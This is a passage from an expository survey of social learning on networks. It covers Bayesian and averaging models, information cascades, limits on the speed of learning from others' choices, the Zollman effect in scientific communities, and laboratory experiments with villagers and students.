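The calculation stays manageable because weights and covariances describe a normal estimate completely. Other kinds of report are harder to use. Suppose each person has a signal about a yes-or-no question and repeatedly announces the answer they consider more likely. Each announcement only rules out some combinations of signals, rather than revealing a sum that others can separate into individual signals. The obvious way to use it is to check every combination, and with 100 people and two possible signals each, there are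 about 10³⁰ of them.

*Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can avoid this kind of difficulty in general, unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. Finding a rational agent's next announcement is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. It is just as hard to tell whether the agent should be almost certain of "yes" or almost certain of "no", so even a rough answer is no easier to find.

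These results concern the worst case. *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (2017) has similar results and also identifies networks on which the calculation is easy, such as transitive networks, where everyone directly observes the people their neighbours observe. It leaves open how hard the calculation is on average.

### Rules that need only local knowledge

People rarely know the whole network. Li and Tan (2020), in *Locally Bayesian learning in networks*, cite a survey of a 36-person start-up where employees' accuracy about other people's connections ranged from 15% to 48%. Agents in their model know only their neighbours and the links between those neighbours, and they behave as if nobody else existed. They report their full beliefs, including how confident they are, and remember all earlier reports. Each agent tracks what every neighbour should believe given the information they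 share. If a neighbour reports something different, the agent concludes that the neighbour has received a new, independent signal and takes it into account.

Li and Tan prove that these agents learn correctly, whatever signals they receive, only on *social quilts*. These are networks of cliques joined like the branches of a tree, so that any two agents on the same loop have a direct link. Each signal then reaches each agent exactly once. A star is a social quilt, since every pair of linked agents is a clique of two, but a ring of more than three agents is not.

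On the loop of four, surveyor 1's reading travels both ways round, reaches surveyor 3 twice, and keeps circulating. Surveyor 2 recognises the copy that she passed on but treats the one from the other direction as new. Each surveyor receives every reading two more times every four rounds, so after 100 rounds each believes they hold 201 readings. The table compares the rules for 100 agents with equally precise normal signals.

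| What agents do | Star | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on tagged signals | 100 signals after 2 rounds | 100 signals after 50 rounds |
| Exchange estimates and know the whole network | 100 after 2 rounds | 100 after 50 rounds |
| Exchange beliefs and know only their neighbourhood | 100 after 2 rounds | 99 after 49 rounds, then repetition |
| Average with equal weights | 8.5 in the long run | 100 in the long run |

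In an earlier draft of *Learning in Local Networks*, Li and Tan (2016) found that the number of copies of a signal grows linearly with time on one loop but exponentially on several loops that share members. When copies grow exponentially, an early misleading signal can outweigh any number of correct ones, and some agents may switch between opinions forever.

Adding links doesn't always help. Suppose surveyors 2 and 4 on the loop of four are also linked to each other, and only surveyor 1 has a reading. Surveyors 2 and 4 both hear it, and each knows the other has heard it, so they count it once. Surveyor 3, who doesn't know that surveyor 1 exists, thinks surveyors 2 and 4 have separate readings and expects each to learn from the other. When their estimates don't move, surveyor 3 concludes that both have just received evidence pointing the other way, and overcorrects.

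Unlike Li and Tan's agents, who remember everything, the agents in *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie, 2017) look only at their neighbours' latest beliefs and ignore how those beliefs came about. They choose between a finite number of possible states and receive new private signals in every round. Molavi and colleagues ask which rules for updating beliefs satisfy a few simple requirements, instead of assuming a particular rule. The names of the states must not matter, and an agent must become more confident of a state when a neighbour does.

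The result depends on a third requirement. If an agent's relative belief in two states depends only on what the neighbours believe about those two, the agent must combine the logarithms of the odds. If the belief in a state depends only on the neighbours' beliefs in that same state, the agent must average the probabilities, as in DeGroot's model. If one neighbour is 50% sure of a state and another is 99% sure, an agent who weights them equally would be 91% sure under the first rule and 74.5% sure under the second.

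Under either rule, everyone eventually learns the true state if they don't stop listening to each other too soon and if they adopt their neighbours' belief whenever the neighbours all agree. For the rule with log odds, the second condition means that the weights must add up to 1. If they add up to 1.1, a signal from 50 rounds ago counts about 117 times as much as a new one, and early mistakes can make people certain of a false state. If they add up to 0.9, a signal that old has lost 99.5% of its weight, and people remain uncertain forever. The surveyors who treated every report as new evidence had weights that added up to 3.

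With new signals in every round, a hub no longer stops a group from learning, because errors in the hub's own signals average out over time, but influence still affects how fast the group learns. Molavi and colleagues show that the rate at which people rule out false states is an average of how informative each agent's signals are, weighted by a measure of the agent's importance in the network. When the weights people place on each other stay constant, this measure is the influence wᵢ. If only one person on the star of 100 has a working instrument, the group learns 50 times as fast when that person is the hub as when that person is anyone else.

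## When people see only each other's actions

A choice, such as which product someone buys, reveals less than an estimate does, and once people start copying each other, their choices may reveal nothing new.

### A queue of captains

Suppose a lake has two channels, and only one is deep enough for boats. Each channel is equally likely to be the deep one. Captains arrive one at a time, and each has a private signal that points to the deep channel with probability q = 0.6. They see which channel every earlier captain took, but not the earlier captains' signals or how their trips ended. A captain who thinks both channels are equally likely to be deep follows their own signal.

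Abhijit Banerjee introduced a model of this kind in 1992, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published another the same year. The version with this tie-breaking rule comes from *Robust Sequential Learning in Random Order Networks* (Guo, Xiong and Gao, 2026).

1. Captain 1 follows her own signal, so everyone can read the signal from her choice.
2. Captain 2 also follows his own signal. If it disagrees with captain 1's choice, the evidence is balanced and he uses his signal to break the tie.
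3. If the first two captains chose the same channel, captain 3 has two signals for it and at most one against. She follows them whatever her own signal, so her choice reveals nothing. Captain 4 is then in the same position, and so is everyone after.
4. If the first two captains chose different channels, their signals cancel out, and captain 3 starts afresh like captain 1.

Once it is best for everyone to ignore their own signals, the queue is in an *information cascade*, and the captains form a *herd*. Each pair of captains starts a herd in the right channel with probability q² and in the wrong one with probability (1 − q)². The herd is therefore right with probability

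q² / (q² + (1 − q)²) = 0.36/0.52 ≈ 69%.

On average, only 3.8 captains reveal their signals, and there is a 2.5% chance that no herd has formed after ten captains. A queue of a million captains is about as reliable as a majority vote among five people (68%) or seven (71%). A majority vote among 101 people would be right 98% of the time. In the queue, nearly everyone is wrong together 31% of the time, and adding captains does not help.

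Herds are also fragile. Captains in the queue are only 69% sure of their channel, no matter how long the queue gets, so a captain with a contrary signal that is right 75% of the time would break away. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) extends social learning from a single yes-or-no question to ranking many items, with each person in the group announcing a guess about one pair.

### Signals strong enough to end a wrong herd

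The captains' signals are *bounded*, since none can shift the odds by more than 3 to 2. Normal signals are *unbounded*, because an extreme reading can shift the odds by any amount. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that if signals are unbounded, only finitely many people in an infinite queue choose wrongly.

Suppose the earlier choices make everyone 99% sure of the wrong channel. Sooner or later, a captain's own signal will favour the other channel by odds of more than 99 to 1, and that captain will choose it. Later captains know that only such a strong signal could have caused this choice, so it is enough to make them favour the other channel too.

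Wrong herds can last a very long time before this happens. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, call learning *efficient* if the expected number of wrong choices is finite. They draw on a result by Dinah Rosenberg and Nicolas Vieille (2019), who found that learning is efficient exactly when

∫₀¹ dx/F(x) < ∞.

F(x) is the probability that a person's own signal leads them to assign a particular state a probability of x or less. If F(x) shrinks like x^α near zero, learning is efficient when α is below 1 and inefficient otherwise. With normal signals, F(x) shrinks faster than any power of x. In that case, the number of wrong choices is always finite, but its average is infinite.

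Brandl and colleagues prove that even if a planner controls what people see of earlier choices, no disclosure rule makes learning efficient when α is 1 or more. Captains who get precise information copy, so the planner learns nothing from their choices. Vaguer information makes their choices reveal more about their signals, but they also make more mistakes.

Payments for choosing the unpopular channel would work, but the planner would have to offer infinitely many people close to the full value of a right choice. The expected total cost can still be as small as the planner likes, because hardly anyone takes the offer. A planner who could order people to rely more on their own signals would also succeed. So the obstacle in the queue is that people want to be right themselves and have no reason to inform those behind them.

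### Seeing only some of the earlier choices

In a network version of the queue, each person sees only some of their predecessors. Acemoglu, Munther Dahleh, Ilan Lobel and Ozdaglar showed in 2011 that with unbounded signals people still learn in the limit if the network has *expanding observations*. For a fixed network, Dasaratha and He (2019) state in *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks* that the position of the most recent person whom agent n sees must grow without limit as n does. The condition fails if everyone watches only the first ten captains, because nobody has more than eleven people's evidence. When it holds, each person can do at least as well as the most recent person they see by copying them. An occasional strong signal lets them do a little better, and these small gains add up along the chain.

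The gains can be very slow. *Lower Bounds on the Rate of Learning in Social Networks* (Lobel, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2009) compares two queues in which each person sees just one earlier choice, either the latest or one picked at random from all the earlier ones. For a broad class of unbounded signals, the nth person's probability of a wrong choice falls at least as fast as an inverse power of n when people see the latest choice, but the guarantee for random choices is only an inverse power of ln n.

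Their example uses signals between 0 and 1, where each signal equals the probability it gives to one of the states. A person relying only on this signal is wrong 25% of the time. Someone who also sees a choice that is wrong with probability e is wrong with probability e − e². If everyone sees the latest choice, the error shrinks by e² from each person to the next. If people see a random earlier choice, person n + 1 does better than person n only by seeing person n's choice, which happens with probability 1/n, so the error shrinks by only e²/n.

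| Position in the queue | Wrong, if people see the latest choice | Wrong, if people see a random earlier choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 8.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 5.3% |

On average, about five of the first thousand people are wrong in the first case and about ninety in the second. Lobel and colleagues conclude that learning is slower when many people observe the same individuals, because new signals take longer to start spreading.

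Even in the faster queue, the error falls like 1/n, so the expected number of wrong choices grows without bound, like ln n. This agrees with the rule for efficient learning, since these signals have α = 1. Brandl and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, the same rule holds whether people see every earlier choice or only the latest one.

### People who decide without looking

When signals are bounded, a group can avoid a wrong herd if some members decide without seeing anyone else's choice. Brandl and colleagues give an example in which each signal is right two thirds of the time, apart from a tiny chance of being decisive. Everyone follows the first person until a decisive signal contradicts them, so a wrong herd forms about one time in three. If the second person can't see the first choice, the third sees two independent choices, and the probability of a wrong herd falls to about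 7/27, or 26%.

The benefit is larger when more people decide alone. Suppose that the first 50 of 1,000 captains do so, with q = 0.6, and that everyone else sees all earlier choices. The later captains are right about 93% of the time, up from 69%. The first 50 are worse off, since they are right only 60% of the time, and the average over all 1,000 is about 91%.

Guo and colleagues, who call such people guinea pigs, study networks in which everyone acts once, in an order that everybody knows. On a complete network, the group herds. If the order is random, adding people with only one link each is enough for nearly everyone to learn in the limit, as long as the number of people added grows without bound as the population does, however slowly.

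A carefully planned order can also work, but whether it does may depend on details unrelated to the network. In one of their examples, agent V first sees the choices of four people who decided alone. A number of followers then each see V's choice and the choice of one other person who decided alone. Finally, agent U sees all the followers' choices.

- If signals are right 75% of the time, V is right 90% of the time. A follower whose own signal and extra contact both contradict V has odds of 9 to 1 against V's odds of 8.7 to 1, and so overrules V. The followers' choices therefore carry new evidence, and with enough of them U is almost certain to be right.
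- If signals are right 80% of the time, V is right 94% of the time. Two contrary signals have odds of 16 to 1 against V's odds of 16.3 to 1, so every follower copies V. U copies V too and is right 94% of the time, however many followers there are.

The switch happens when signals are right about 79% of the time. Above that point, better signals stop the network from learning.

### When actions reveal beliefs exactly

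In Dasaratha and He's model, each action reveals exactly how likely the agent thinks each state is, so no information is lost to coarse choices. Signals are normally distributed. Agents act once, know the whole network, and correct for overlapping sources as well as possible, so any information they still lose is due to the network alone. Dasaratha and He measure accuracy by each agent's effective number of signals.

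In the paper's smallest example, agents 2 and 3 both see agent 1, and agent 4 sees agents 2 and 3 but not agent 1. Agent 4 can't tell how much of what 2 and 3 have in common came from agent 1, so its belief is worth 3⅔ signals out of 4. If agent 4 also saw agent 1, it could easily correct for this, and its belief would be worth all 4.

The loss is much larger if agent 1 has 100 observers. Each observer's estimate is the average of agent 1's signal and their own. A final agent who averages all 100 estimates puts half the weight on agent 1's signal and half on the observers' 100 signals combined. If each signal has precision 1, this average has variance 1/4 + 1/400, the same as the average of about 3.96 independent signals. The final agent's own signal raises this to 4.96, out of 102 signals in the group. Without agent 1, the observers' estimates would be independent, and the final agent's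 estimate would be as precise as 101 independent signals.

The same thing happens repeatedly when people arrive in *generations*, for example as cohorts in a firm. Suppose each generation has K members, who see all the members of the previous generation and nobody earlier. If each member of one generation has an estimate worth r signals, r − 1 of them come from what the whole generation saw and one is the member's own. Averaging the K estimates removes most of the noise in the members' own signals but none of the noise they share. The average has variance (r − 1 + 1/K)/r², so after adding a signal of their own, members of the next generation have an estimate worth

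r²/(r − 1 + 1/K) + 1

signals. As r grows, this approaches r + 2 − 1/K.

| Members per generation (K) | New signals per generation | Signals absorbed per generation in the long run | Fraction absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 75% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.9 | 19% |
| 100 | 100 | 1.99 | 2% |

Dasaratha and He call the last column *aggregative efficiency*. With 100 members, the second generation's estimates are worth 101 signals, and the tenth generation's are worth only about 117 out of a possible 901.

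Seeing fewer people or more past generations hardly changes this. If all agents see the same number of people and any two agents in a generation have the same number of contacts in common, each generation still adds fewer than two signals in the long run. If everyone sees all the members of several past generations, the limit is four signals per generation, however many generations they see. Less information is lost in friendship networks. In calculations on Facebook networks from 100 college campuses, agents absorbed between 26% and 75% of the signals, and much of the variation was due to how often a person's friends were also friends with each other.

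A little extra communication can recover almost all the information. Suppose each newcomer has a mentor in the previous generation who reveals their own original signal. The newcomer can subtract that signal from the mentor's estimate to find what the whole generation had in common, and then subtract this common part from everyone else's estimates. The newcomer then loses fewer than K signals in total.

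Dividing people into separate groups helps only some of them. Suppose each generation of a firm has 100 workers and one executive, who sees all the previous generation's workers. If every worker also sees all of them, the executive and each worker gain 1.99 signals per generation. If the workers instead form 50 separate pairs, the executive gains 75 signals per generation and each worker only 1.5.

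### Choosing again and again

In all these models, each person receives one signal and acts once. Now suppose that in every round, each person in a fixed group of n receives a new private signal, chooses between two options, and sees their neighbours' past choices. They never find out whether a choice paid off, so they have no reason to try an option just to test it.

Everyone eventually learns the right option, even someone who sees nobody else, but the speed varies. The *speed* is r if the probability of a wrong choice in round t falls roughly like e^(−rt). When each signal is right with probability q, an isolated person has a speed of −½ ln(4q(1 − q)), or 0.020 for q = 0.6 and 0.51 for q = 0.9. A group of n people who see all of each other's signals learns n times as fast.

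Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, calculated how often rational agents with q = 0.6 would choose correctly if each cared only about the current round. Agents make their first choice before any signal arrives, so by round 3 each has two signals of their own.

| Round | Alone | 4 people who see choices | 8 people who see choices | 4 people who see signals | 8 people who see signals |
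|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 68% | 73% | 71% | 79% |
| 10 | 73% | 79% | 84% | 89% | 96% |
| 20 | 81% | 86% | 90% | 96% | over 99% |

Eight people who see only each other's choices need 20 rounds to become about as accurate as four people who see each other's signals are after 10.

### A ceiling on speed

Matan Harel, Mossel, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz showed in 2021 that adding people can't raise the speed of learning beyond a fixed limit if everyone sees everyone else's choices and cares only about the current round. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2023), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, prove this for any network in which information can travel from every agent to every other, however patient the agents are. They show by contradiction that the speed can't exceed 2b in any equilibrium, where b is the most that one signal can change the logarithm of the odds.

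1. All agents learn at the same speed, because each can copy a neighbour's last choice and so do almost as well as the neighbour.
2. If this speed is r, an outsider who saw only the choices that one agent sees would also become surer at speed r. The log odds from these choices therefore grow by at least r per round.
3. An agent's private signals can add at most 2b per round to what the choices already reveal. The factor of 2 is there because the agent's own past choices have already given away something about the signals.
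4. If r were above 2b, the choices would eventually outweigh any private signals. Every agent would then ignore their own signals, and choices would stop revealing anything new.
5. The evidence from choices would stop growing, which contradicts step 2.

Patient agents might sometimes choose the option they think is worse to draw out information from their neighbours. But once they are nearly sure of the state, the immediate loss exceeds any possible gain. Patience therefore affects how long they might do this, but not the ceiling.

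With q = 0.9, b is ln 9, or about 2.2, and the ceiling is 4.4. That is 8.6 times an isolated person's speed, so 1,000 people who see only each other's choices can't learn faster in the long run than ten who share their signals. At least 99% of the information in the 1,000 people's signals is lost. Some agents can exceed the ceiling if information flows only one way. In a star where the centre sees everyone and the outer agents see nobody, the centre's speed grows in proportion to n, while the outer agents learn only as fast as they would alone. Huang and colleagues prove that in every finite network at least one agent learns no faster than the ceiling.

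### The ceiling without incentives

In the queue, a planner who could give orders would make learning efficient. One might expect the same here, but Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, proves that for any number of agents, any network and any strategies at all, at least one agent's speed stays below a fixed limit. For signals that are right with probability q, the limit is

(2q − 1) ln(q/(1 − q)).

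This limit is always less than four times an isolated person's speed. With q = 0.75, the limit is 0.549 and an isolated person's speed is 0.144, so four people who share signals learn faster than the slowest member of any group whose members see only each other's choices. In the example with q = 0.9, the limit lowers the ceiling from 8.6 to 3.4 times an isolated person's speed.

Brandl's simplest proof gives a somewhat higher limit. Suppose all agents learn faster than that limit. If the state is A, then from some round on they almost always choose option A, so any sequence of private signals that would make one of them switch must be extremely improbable in that state. These sequences are more probable when the state is B, but only by a factor that depends on the strength of the signals. If the agents learn fast enough, the sequences remain so improbable that there is a real chance that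 nobody ever switches. Everyone then chooses A forever although the state is B, which contradicts the assumption that they learn.

An agent's choice thus has to depend on the agent's signals to inform others, but it has to follow the group to be right nearly all the time. Some agents can learn fast if others sacrifice accuracy. For example, half the group could always choose whatever their latest signal favours, and the other half could learn from them at a speed proportional to n, but the first half would never improve.

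Large groups can get close to Brandl's limit. On a complete network, they do so if each agent follows their own signals when these favour one state about as strongly as expected by that round, and otherwise follows the most popular choice of the previous round. But this strategy is not an equilibrium, because each agent would do better by always following the most popular choice. It is not known whether any network has an equilibrium in which every agent learns faster than they would alone. Huang and colleagues note that the question is open even for two agents who see each other and care only about the current round.

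### What the speeds measure

These ceilings are consistent with the earlier result that the probability of failure on a complete network shrinks like exp(−ε²τn/2), because that result describes how learning improves with population size, while the ceilings limit how fast agents learn over time. If the agents exchanged tagged signals on a complete network, they would learn n times as fast as one person, with no ceiling. The limit arises only because they have to communicate through the same choices they want to get right. Brandl points out that if each state had two equally good options, agents could use the choice between them to pass on their signals without making mistakes, and the ceiling would disappear.

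The ceiling is also a poor guide to the first few rounds. Suppose 1,000 people with q = 0.6 all see each other's choices. In the first round, everyone follows their own signal, so in the second round everyone can use 1,000 independent signals. The probability that the majority of these signals is wrong is about one in ten billion. An isolated person would need about a thousand rounds to reach that level. In the long run, the speed can't exceed 0.081 per round, but by then the group has hardly anything left to learn.

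No such early jump occurs on sparse networks. Huang and colleagues calculated the first ten rounds for people on a line who see only their two neighbours' choices and care only about the current round. In every round, however long the line, they were right less often than a group of five people who shared their signals would be.

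## When the evidence has to be produced

When captains copy each other, their private signals stay hidden but still exist. In many other situations, there is no evidence until somebody acts. Farmers learn how a new crop does in their soil only by planting it, and doctors learn whether a new treatment works only by giving it to patients. If the first results are discouraging, everyone may return to the familiar option, and then no new evidence arrives to correct them if they were wrong.

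Statisticians call the one-person version of this choice a *bandit problem*, after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler has to play a machine to learn how often it pays out.

### Farmers who watch their neighbours

*Learning from Neighbours* (Bala and Goyal, 1998) studies bandit problems on a network. In a simple case, farmers know that an old crop succeeds half the time, but not whether a new crop succeeds 60% or 40% of the time. Each season, they plant the crop they think will do better, see their own result and their neighbours' results, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They never plant a crop just to learn about it, and they don't use their neighbours' choices to infer results they can't see.

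Each success with the new crop multiplies the odds that it is the better one by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Farmers who come to think the new crop is less than 50% likely to be better go back to the old one, and they learn nothing about the new crop from growing it.

On a connected network, all farmers end up with the same long-run payoff, because anyone who keeps seeing a neighbour do better eventually switches. They therefore all adopt the better crop or all give it up. A finite group always has some chance of giving it up, since a long enough run of early failures will discourage everybody.

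### The royal family

An infinite population can fail too. In *Learning from Neighbors*, an earlier version of the paper, Bala and Goyal (1996) imagine an endless row of farmers. Each farmer sees the farmer on either side, as well as the same five farmers, the "royal family". Suppose the new crop is better and everyone starts out between 50% and 69% sure of this, so everyone plants it in the first season.

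With probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, all five royal farmers fail. Every other farmer then sees at least five failures and at most three successes, which can come only from their own planting and their two neighbours'. Seeing at least two more failures than successes divides the odds by at least 2.25, which pushes every belief below one half. The whole population returns to the old crop permanently, although 60% of an infinite number of first plantings succeeded.

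The royal family gives a few people's results too much weight, as a hub does under averaging. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) show that a royal family can also prevent learning when people start with private signals of limited strength and see only each other's choices.

Without the royal family, the population very likely learns. With probability 1/3, a farmer's failures with the new crop never outnumber the successes. If this is true of a farmer and both neighbours, which has probability 1/27, that farmer never gives up the crop. A ring of 300 farmers contains 100 non-overlapping neighbourhoods, so the chance that this happens in none of them is (26/27)¹⁰⁰, or 2.3%. With 600 farmers it is 0.05%. One persistent farmer is enough for the population to learn, because everyone ends up with the same payoff. The true risk of not learning is lower than these figures, since a farmer can also have some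 bad luck without giving up.

Bala and Goyal prove that a population with a small royal family also learns if its members' initial beliefs vary so widely that some members are almost certain of the truth.

### One round among four researchers

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) applies the model to scientists. In its example, four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only C and D test the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both tests go badly. A bad result has probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each one multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 2/3.

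If all four share their results, D's odds fall from 0.66/0.34 = 1.94 to 1.94 × 4/9 = 0.86, a probability of 0.46. The others started out less confident, so nobody tests the treatment again. The probability that both tests go badly is 0.4², or 16%.

Now suppose the four form a ring in the order A, C, B, D, so that C and D don't hear from each other.

| Researcher | Belief before the tests | Belief if everyone shares results | Belief on the ring A, C, B, D |
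|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

On the ring, D has seen only one bad result and keeps testing. If later tests are like the first, the chance that D never gives up is at least one in three. B will rejoin once D's good results outnumber the new bad ones by three, and A once they do by four. If the order around the ring were A, B, C, D instead, C and D would hear each other's results, and the treatment would be lost as before.

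When a group's signals are fixed, communication can't change how much evidence exists. Here it can, because the group is limited to two results if C and D communicate but may get any number if they don't.

### Reliable but slow

Zollman simulated groups of up to about ten researchers on three networks: the complete network, the ring (which he calls the cycle), and the *wheel*, a ring with one member linked to everyone. The new method succeeds with probability 0.501 and the old one with probability 0.5. Each researcher applies their preferred method 1,000 times per round. Initial beliefs are random, and a run ends when everybody uses the old method or everybody is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

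For every group size, the ring found the better method most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. With ten researchers, the ring succeeded in about 97% of runs and the complete network in about 89%. But when the complete network succeeded, it was much faster than the ring, and the wheel was again in between.

He then tried every possible network of three to six people. Among the six-person networks, *density*, the share of possible links that exist, predicted success better than any other common measure. Differences in how many links each member had did not matter, so the wheel's problem was its number of links rather than the central position of one member. In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any link would have split the group in two. The five fastest networks were complete or nearly complete.

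Unlucky results influence more researchers on dense networks. After disappointing results, about four times as many researchers changed methods in the complete network of six as in the most reliable network. When only one researcher was still testing the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round.

If the old method is better, every connected network eventually settles on it, so a sparse network is no more reliable and just takes longer to stop using the worse method. Zollman concludes that the best network depends on whether speed or accuracy matters more.

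### A narrow range

Zollman reported that changing the difference between the methods did not change the ranking of the three networks. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a wider range of settings, running each setting at least 10,000 times. They call the ring's advantage over the complete network the *Zollman effect*. The table shows how it changes for ten researchers who each run 1,000 trials per round.

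| Success rate of the new method | Chance that one researcher's 1,000 trials have fewer than 500 successes | Ring's advantage in reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | about 8 percentage points |
| 0.51 | 25% | less than 2 points |
| 0.525 | 5% | none |

When results are clear enough, every network finds the better method, and the ring only takes longer. The ring's advantage in accuracy also shrinks in larger groups. With 100 researchers and a success rate of 0.501, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs, after an average of 20 rounds, while the ring found it in every run, after an average of 1,977. At 1,000 trials per person per round, the ring needs almost 200 million trials, compared with 2 million for the complete network, to gain less than one percentage point.

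In these settings, the mistake that the ring prevents is also small, since settling on the worse method causes one extra failure per thousand patients. The harm can be greater when data are scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues found that when the better method has a success rate of 0.51, the ring's advantage grows as researchers make fewer trials per round, so it could matter for a rare disease. They never found a setting in which the complete network was more reliable than the ring. They conclude that sparse networks help only when the group is small, the batches of data are small and the methods are hard to tell apart, and that nobody knows which real communities are like this.

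The best-known historical example is also disputed. Zollman suggested that research on peptic ulcers went wrong after a widely read study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach. Doctors then concentrated on stomach acid for decades, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium causes most ulcers. But the historical record suggests that researchers had abandoned the bacterial hypothesis before the 1954 study appeared. Real cases are also hard to test by experiment because, as Zollman (2025) points out, an experimenter might change the links among five or ten people, but hardly among a thousand.

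### Other ways to keep the trials going

Sparse networks help because some researchers keep testing a method that others have dropped. Zollman calls this *transient diversity* because the disagreement has to last long enough to correct early mistakes and then end. According to *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, many other mechanisms that help teams solve problems, including people's reluctance to change their behaviour, work the same way.

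Stubbornness can reverse the ranking of the networks. In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman let researchers consider every possible success rate and gave them initial beliefs of different strengths. A belief could be as weak as if it came from two successes and two failures, or as strong as if it came from 3,500 of each. After 470 successes in 1,000 trials, the weakly held estimate falls from 50% to 47.0%, while the strongly held one falls only to 49.6%. Either stubbornness or limited communication alone can protect a group from settling too early on the worse option. But when initial beliefs are very strong, the complete network does best, because researchers on the ring see too little evidence to change their minds, and many groups still disagree after 10,000 rounds.

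Groups can also produce evidence through deliberate experiments. In a 2016 model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, agents usually choose the option with the best record among the results they have seen, but sometimes try the other one. When Rosenstock and colleagues reran it with groups of eight, groups on a ring earned more than groups on a complete network if agents explored 5% of the time, and less if they explored 35% of the time. Both differences shrank as the better option's advantage grew.

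In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compare the effects of density, community size, the strength of initial beliefs, learning methods and weak ties. They find that reducing connectivity is only one of five ways to avoid settling on a conclusion too early. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer remedies that let everyone keep using all the data, such as exploring more or requiring more evidence for a conclusion.

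Dense networks don't have this drawback if evidence keeps arriving whatever people believe. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulate 24 scientists who compare two theories of combustion, one based on oxygen and the other on a supposed substance called phlogiston. All receive observations in every round, whichever theory they favour. After 80 rounds, the observations change to favour oxygen, but only four scientists see this clearly. The other 20 come to support oxygen faster on the complete network than on the ring, where their support is still rising after 600 rounds.

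### Leaving the trials to others

Zollman's researchers stop testing because they become discouraged. People who think ahead may also stop because they expect to learn from someone else's tests. In *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (Manso and Pourbabaee, 2022, revised November 2026), people choose twice between a safe option that pays 0 and a risky one, and they may see each other's results between the two choices.

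Suppose a good risky option pays 1 half the time and −0.5 otherwise, and a bad one always pays −0.5, so a single success proves that the option is good. Two people each believe it is good with probability 0.6 and give two periods equal weight. A first trial loses 0.05 on average, but it may show that the option is worth choosing in the second period.

If the two can't see each other's results, both try the risky option. If each is certain to see the other's result, a second trial adds useful information only when the first one fails, and just one of them tries it. One person stops trying it once the probability of seeing the other's result passes two thirds, and their combined expected payoff then falls by a quarter, from 0.05 to 0.0375. The person who stops loses nothing, but the one who continues loses half of their payoff. When each is certain to see the other's result, the total returns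 only to 0.05, compared with 0.0625 if both kept trying.

The loss is sudden because one of the two trials disappears at once. In larger groups, people may instead each try the risky option with some probability. Manso and Pourbabaee show that this probability falls as connections increase, by just enough to keep the expected payoff per person constant. In very large Erdős–Rényi networks, more links never lower the average payoff, but for intermediate beliefs they eventually stop raising it, because people see more of each other's results but produce fewer of them.

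## Experiments with people on small networks

The models disagree about how groups learn largely because they assume different things about people. Some assume that people remember where each signal came from, and others assume that people average whatever they hear. In a laboratory, experimenters can choose the state, the signals and the network, so they know which answer the pooled evidence favours and can compare what people do with what each model predicts.

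### Villagers and students

Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, ran a guessing game with 665 people from 19 villages in Karnataka, India, and with 350 students at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. Participants played in groups of seven. One bag held five yellow balls and two blue, and another held five blue and two yellow. The experimenters picked a bag at random and gave each participant a private signal, a colour that matched the majority in the bag with probability 5/7. Everyone had a drawing of the network with their own position marked. In every round, all seven guessed which bag it was and then saw their neighbours' guesses. Games lasted six rounds on average, and participants won a prize if their guess in one randomly chosen round was correct.

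Since people could pass on only a guess, averaging means going with the majority of one's own and one's neighbours' latest guesses. Averagers and Bayesians both follow their own signal in the first round and join the majority they can see in the second. They differ only from the third round on, and the experimenters chose networks that make this difference as large as possible.

One difference concerns *clans*, groups whose members each have at least as many links inside the group as outside it. Suppose three friends are all linked to each other and each has two other neighbours. If they follow the majority, then once all three guess yellow, each will always see at least three yellow guesses out of five, counting their own, and they will guess yellow forever, whatever the other four people find out. The table shows how often participants did things that Bayesians in a group of Bayesians would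 never do. Each figure is based on 33 to 159 cases.

| Behaviour | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| A clan keeps a wrong guess that Bayesians would have changed | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Someone fails to copy a neighbour who sees everything they see and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| Someone reacts to a neighbour whose later guesses can't contain anything new | 93.1% | 61.4% |
| Someone who could work out what most of the seven signals were abandons that answer when averaging calls for it | 94.5% | 60.0% |

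Chandrasekhar and colleagues then estimated which mixture of Bayesians and averagers best explains the whole course of the games. They estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesians. The standard errors are 13 and 18 percentage points, so there may have been no Bayesians among the villagers, and the students' share could be from about 14% to 86%. Double counting was therefore common in both places, and much more so in the villages.

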